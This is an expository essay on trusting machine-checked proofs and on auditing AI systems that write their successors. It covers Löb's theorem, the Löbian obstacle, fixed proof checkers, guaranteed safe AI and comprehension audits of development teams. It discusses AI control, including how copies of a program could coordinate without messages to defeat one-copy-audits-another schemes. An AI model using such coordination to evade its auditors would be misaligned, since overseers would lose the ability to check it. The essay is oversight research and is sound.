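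Guu ran into these problems while formalizing a famous connection between two distant parts of mathematics. The Monster is the largest of the sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no regular family. The smallest space on which it acts nontrivially has 196,883 dimensions. The function j, from the theory of elliptic curves, has 196,884 as a coefficient. The theorem Guu formalized explains why the two numbers are so close. It describes an algebraic structure whose symmetry group is the Monster and whose dimensions are the coefficients of j − 744.

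Most of the material already existed in two separate repositories, one about such algebraic structures (vertex operator algebras, or VOAs) and the other about finite simple groups. Connecting them took three steps:

1. The group repository used newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, so the project first had to move the VOA repository to compatible versions.
2. Both repositories contained an object called the Griess algebra, but with different coordinates and different Lean types. The project constructed a translation between the two and proved that it preserves the algebra's product and its bilinear form, which is a generalized dot product.
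3. The project then used the translation to carry the needed fact about the group from one repository to the other.

The proof relies on the project's own modified copy of the VOA repository, fixed at one version. Lean checks the proof against that copy, but someone still has to decide who will maintain it. The original repository changed while Guu was writing the paper, and its next release independently proved the same theorem and added a version of a broader conjecture by John Conway and Simon Norton. The added result shows that suitable groups exist, but not that they are the ones Conway and Norton specified, so a reader who upgrades has another statement to examine.

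Guu doesn't propose a numbering scheme or a new tool. The paper's recommendations are about people:

- Each repository should have trusted maintainers with enough expertise to judge whether a change preserves the mathematical meaning, and they should take responsibility for the versions they support.
- When maintainers correct an error, they should tell users which results it affects. A successful rebuild doesn't tell them that.
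- A project that upgrades should review the changed definitions as well as repair its proofs. A project that stays on an old version doesn't benefit from later corrections, and catching up gets harder as the versions drift apart.
- Reviewers should check what a connection between two repositories means, even after Lean has accepted it.

Without this work, Guu warns, libraries build up "semantic debt": people reuse definitions that nobody has checked, then build more on top of them.

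The last recommendation matters because Lean can't determine whether two systems count as "the same". That depends on what somebody plans to do with them. For example, doubling pairs the whole numbers one-to-one with the even numbers and preserves addition: 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. But it doesn't preserve multiplication, since 3 · 4 = 12 becomes 6 · 8 = 24, which is false.

But some successful builds can show that a change preserves meaning, contrary to Guu's claim. If a person has audited the old definition of `IsEven` and the build includes a proof that the new one is equivalent, the audit carries over, as long as the definitions that `IsEven` depends on haven't changed. A program could also save each audited statement with all its definitions written out, compare it with the new version after every update, and show people only the differences. Maintainers would then have to read only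 the definitions that changed without a proof of equivalence. Proving equivalence can be a substantial project, as the Griess algebra shows, but models are now good at such projects.

Isabelle's archive, Mathlib and seL4 follow the practices with the longest record. These projects rebuild everything when something changes, have the people who make a change help repair what it breaks, and keep old releases available. All three also have expert maintainers, which fits Guu's main recommendation, but nobody has compared them with similar libraries that lack such maintainers. The case for explicit roles and modules in rule bases rests mostly on the experience of a few companies. Automatic comparison of audited statements is promising but largely untested over long periods. A good start would be to count how many updates in Mathlib's history changed a theorem's meaning without breaking its proof.

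## Auditing systems that check or build their successors

AI models now write much of the software behind the next AI models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of each company's new code. Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output. A person can approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, who used OpenAI's models to find three of the errors in Lean's kernel, wrote this year, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

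Suppose system A writes system B, B writes C, and each also helps write the specification and the checker for the next. Even a thorough audit of A covers less of the current system with each generation. If A could prove that B is trustworthy, and B could prove the same about C, people would only need to audit A. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, limits how far this can work.

### Löb's theorem

Take a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic, so that it can express claims about its own proofs. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed as a statement inside T. If T trusted its own proofs of φ, it would prove □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb showed that T can prove this only when it can already prove φ:

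```
if  T ⊢ (□φ → φ),  then  T ⊢ φ
```

The proof uses Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences to construct a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Reasoning inside T, suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ", since the two are equivalent. And T proves "T proves L", because it can check the proof of L line by line. Combining these gives a proof of φ. This establishes □L → □φ.
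2. By assumption, □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can check that proof too, so it proves □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give φ.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent". A consistent T can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

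Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem, due to Andrew Critch, for proofs of bounded length. Suppose two copies of a program can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. Critch's version implies that both will find a proof if the limit is high enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Programs can therefore coordinate without exchanging any messages, which matters to an auditor who uses one copy of a system to check another.

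### Why a system can't vouch for its successor

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, applies the theorem to a simple design for a cautious agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component may suggest another action, but it must attach a proof in T that the suggestion is at least as good as the default by the agent's own measure. The agent acts on the suggestion if the proof checks and otherwise takes the default.

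This works well for a single decision. Now suppose the suggestion is to replace the agent with a successor that has the same design and uses the same T:

1. The agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the default.
2. It can read the successor's code and prove that the successor departs from the default only when it has a valid proof. So for any such action a, the agent knows □good(a).
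3. To get from □good(a) to good(a), it needs □good(a) → good(a) for every possible action, because it doesn't know which one the successor will choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove good(a) for every action, including the most destructive one available.

Therefore, if T proves only true things, the agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were looking for "tiling" agents, which could indefinitely approve successors that share their design, as one tile can be repeated to cover a floor.

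The agent can't avoid step 3 by predicting the successor's choices one by one. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They doubt that real systems will base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but they consider proofs the best available model of trusting a reasoner whose conclusions one can't predict. People who audit an AI more capable than themselves are in the same position as the agent.

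Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, has the same difficulty. It is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search, once it proves that rewriting now is more useful than searching further. Fallenstein and Soares note that their agent essentially becomes a Gödel machine if it keeps the same design at later steps by default, and that proving what such a machine needs to prove would be very hard.

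Today's self-modifying systems mostly don't use proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that look promising. The paper reports a mismatch between how well a version scores on programming benchmarks and how much it can improve itself further. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a version's descendants will perform, even on the skill that the benchmark measures.

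The Löbian obstacle applies to general trust in proofs that A hasn't seen. It doesn't stop A from proving that B's sorting routine sorts, or that B still contains a particular safety check, because those claims don't depend on whether B's future proofs are sound.

### Ways around the obstacle

T can't be fixed by adding an assumption that its own proofs are reliable, because by Löb's theorem this makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions that can follow, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is fine, so the button will get pressed either way. It therefore waits, but its future self is in the same situation and waits too, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent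 that reasons in ordinary set theory can't justify trusting its future self, so it presses the button.

A less drastic fix is to let each system approve only successors that use a weaker theory. Let T₁ be the set theory ZFC plus the assumption that what ZFC proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses ZFC and can't approve another. People have to judge whether the strongest theory in the series is sound, because no theory in the series can prove it.

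Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of sound theories in which each can prove that the next is correct about a limited kind of claim. A typical example is "for every time t, the system does nothing forbidden up to t", where a program can check each t separately. This allows an unlimited number of replacements. But each successor must use a different theory from its predecessor, and people still have to accept the whole sequence and decide what counts as forbidden.

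Another option, from *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is to let the new system prove theorems but not act on them. For a system that rewrites its own code, this could mean locking parts of it. Somebody has to decide which parts to lock, and the older system remains responsible for everything that happens outside the computer.

Notes from a later MIRI workshop, *Vingean Reflection*, list problems that these fixes leave open. An agent that proves a theorem and writes it in a notebook can't rely on the entry a week later, because it then knows only that it once had a proof. An agent with a strict safety requirement might want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will stay safe. A commenter on the notes argues that for every decision, some version of the agent should have done the verification itself instead of leaving it to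 another version.

If there is room to store the proof beside the theorem, the agent can solve the notebook problem simply by checking the proof again. People can likewise recheck a Lean proof if its exported derivation is kept.

Giving up formal proof may not be enough to escape the theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent when the agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system of heuristic arguments, which produce best guesses that later arguments can revise, could plausibly trust itself. Even then, people would have to judge how much risk to accept from an argument that isn't a proof.

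### A checker that stays fixed

The most practical approach is to keep a small checker outside the system and require a finished proof for every change. This approach doesn't rely on proofs that nobody has produced yet, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example in Lean. Its users can change the interpreter, the program that runs their programs, from within. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but the proposal must include a Lean proof that the changed interpreter preserves existing behavior. In this interpreter's language, `(+ 1 2)` means 1 + 2, while `(2 3 4)` ordinarily makes no sense because 2 isn't a function. One accepted change makes a leading number multiply whatever follows it, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24 and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. A change that doubles every numerical result has no valid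 proof, so the checker rejects it.

The checker guarantees only what its rule requires. Someone who types `(2 3 4)` when they meant `(+ 2 3 4)` used to get an error and now gets 24 rather than the intended 9. The proof is still valid because the rule requires only that what worked before keeps working. In Amin's design, a checker one level up can approve changes to the rule itself, so a person has to decide at which level the changes stop.

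What if a system writes a new checker to replace the old one? It helps to separate two claims:

```
the new checker accepts a proof of φ  →  T proves φ
T proves φ                            →  φ is true
```

T can often prove the upper line, which is only about whether a program follows T's rules. Lean4Lean aims to prove a result of this kind. Löb's theorem shows that T can't prove the lower line in general, so people have to assume it when they decide to accept T's axioms. They don't have to decide again for each new checker.

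A fault in the old checker poses a serious risk during the handover, though. If it makes the checker wrongly accept the proof about the new one, every later generation can inherit the error. Before switching, auditors should run that proof through several independent checkers, and they should keep the old checkers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed making proof checking the basis of AI safety. They argue that people don't need to understand a powerful AI, or even its proofs, if they can write down what it must never do and trust a proof checker a few hundred lines long. AI systems would write programs along with proofs that they meet these requirements, and special hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. Neural networks are hard to prove things about, so Tegmark and Omohundro hope AI tools can extract what a network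 has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, in a form that people can audit

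Suppose a hospital uses a learned program to control a drug pump. The world model is that a patient retains at most 90 percent of the drug from one hour to the next, and that each dose d raises the concentration by d. The specification is that the concentration never exceeds 10 milligrams per liter. A simple gate enforces this by allowing a dose only when

```
0.9 · c + d ≤ 10
```

where c is the current concentration. If c starts at 10 or less, the concentration an hour later is at most 0.9c + d, so it stays within the limit, and the same argument covers every later hour. The learned program can choose doses by any method within the gate. Engineers could replace it with a successor that nobody understands, and the proof would still hold.

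The main objection is that the world model and the specification may be too large or too inexact for anyone to audit. Even the pump's model can be too inexact. A patient with kidney failure might retain 97 percent of the drug. At a concentration of 10, the gate allows a dose of 1, which takes this patient to 10.7. The proof is still valid, but the patient has had an overdose. Fetzer's gap between a derivation and a physical machine extends here to the patient. A general-purpose AI would need a model that includes people, companies and other software, along with a formal definition of harm. Such a model could be as hard to read as the AI itself, and if an AI wrote it, auditors would have gained little.

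Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include uncertainty, even where nobody can assign probabilities, and the guarantee can be a limit on the chance of harm. The model can also be deliberately pessimistic. If the pump's model assumes that patients may retain *all* of the drug, the gate becomes c + d ≤ 10, and the patient with kidney failure is safe. But a patient who retains 90 percent would then settle at a concentration of at most about 9.1 instead of 10, which might be too low for some drugs to work. Both models also leave out any dose of the same drug that a nurse gives by injection.

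This reply is convincing for pumps, computer chips and other systems whose important effects people can list, but much less so for an assistant that writes, persuades and runs other programs. This is because nobody knows how to define "doesn't mislead the user" formally, and a model with sufficiently pessimistic assumptions would rule out nearly everything useful.

The systems people had built by 2026 fit this division. The seL4 proofs cover an operating-system kernel, Amazon's system checks statements against written policies, and Amin's checker guards an interpreter. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the framework through its Safeguarded AI program. But the accuracy proofs for tiny neural networks described earlier don't yet extend to a whole language model.

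### Testing whether a team understands its own work

Most of what AI developers build comes with no formal proof at all, so Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the people instead. In a comprehension audit, a development team has to explain its own work to independent experts. The procedure has six stages:

1. Auditors with the skills of a subject expert learn the developer's systems and methods.
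2. They follow its code, experiments and release plans, and look for signs that nobody is reading the output.
3. They choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because they look risky. A contribution is a meaningful piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, however many AI agents took part.
4. They prepare questions without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer for them.
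5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has remedied it, and repeated failures can force the developer to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal.
6. A review board looks for trends and adjusts the standards.

At least one person on the team must be able to explain each important aspect, and the auditors look for evidence that the team understood it when they approved it. How much the team has to know depends on the subject:

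| Required level | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behavior of the code, and the reasons for decisions along the way |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model, and why it behaves as it does |

The last row keeps the standard achievable, because nobody can fully explain a large neural network. It also means a team could pass while knowing little about what its new model has learned.

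Random selection can detect a widespread problem with few audits. If a fraction p of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits give a 99 percent chance when a quarter of contributions would fail. When only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits. These figures hold only if auditors recognize every failure they examine. If they recognized only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17.

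Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Even the two worked examples in the paper are fictional, and Claude Fable drafted them. The evidence so far is about the problem rather than the remedy. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed proposed code changes on GitHub from 224 organizations with open-source AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the second quarter of 2026:

- Regular contributors submitted a median of 183 percent more code.
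- People formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no detected AI use, the same share as before.
- For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share fell from about 50 percent to under 30.
- Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes with detected AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes.

The drop in comments is partly due to the larger volume of code. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, the number of comments per line would fall to 35 percent of its earlier level. So reviewers may be working as hard as ever, but each line gets much less of their attention. Comments are also a rough measure of understanding, and companies with closed code may work differently. A randomized study by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, measured understanding more directly and found that developers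 who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without it.

The proposed pilot would consist of at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, though neither has agreed to let them test staff. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy. It would help to add a control group of people who spend a day studying a contribution they had no part in, and see whether auditors can tell them from the real team.

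### Who checks the checker?

Anyone who relies on a checker also relies on whatever established that it works. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, worry that this leads to a regress. Proof assistants have tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can audit in full, and they depend on compilers, operating systems and processors that are even harder to inspect. Faults have occurred at several of these levels. Rocq, then called Coq, once had a kernel bug that let it accept false theorems, and a 1994 Pentium processor got some divisions wrong.

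Yu and Jia propose that every proof should have a shortened version that fits the time and resources of whoever has to verify it and stays close enough to the original in meaning. They call this principle Human Understandability. The shortened version replaces the omitted parts with cryptographic hashes, short codes that would change if someone altered the hidden text. A hash shows only that the text is unchanged, so the reader still needs a checker to confirm that the omitted parts are valid. Yu and Jia also acknowledge that there is no standard measure of how much meaning is lost in shortening, and that some proofs may have no suitable shortened version.

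A small fixed checker handles the regress better because only its kernel has to be right, and people can read and test a kernel like HOL Light's, which has 400 lines. Running several checkers on different machines removes most of the remaining risk from compilers and processors. The regress can then end in ordinary evidence, though not in certainty.

The answer works only if the system under audit can't alter the checker or the machine that runs it. It covers only work that comes with a formal proof, which excludes nearly everything about how a large neural network behaves. It also requires people who can still read those 400 lines. A developer could test this with a comprehension audit, asking the checker's maintainers to explain, without AI help, why each rule in the kernel is safe.
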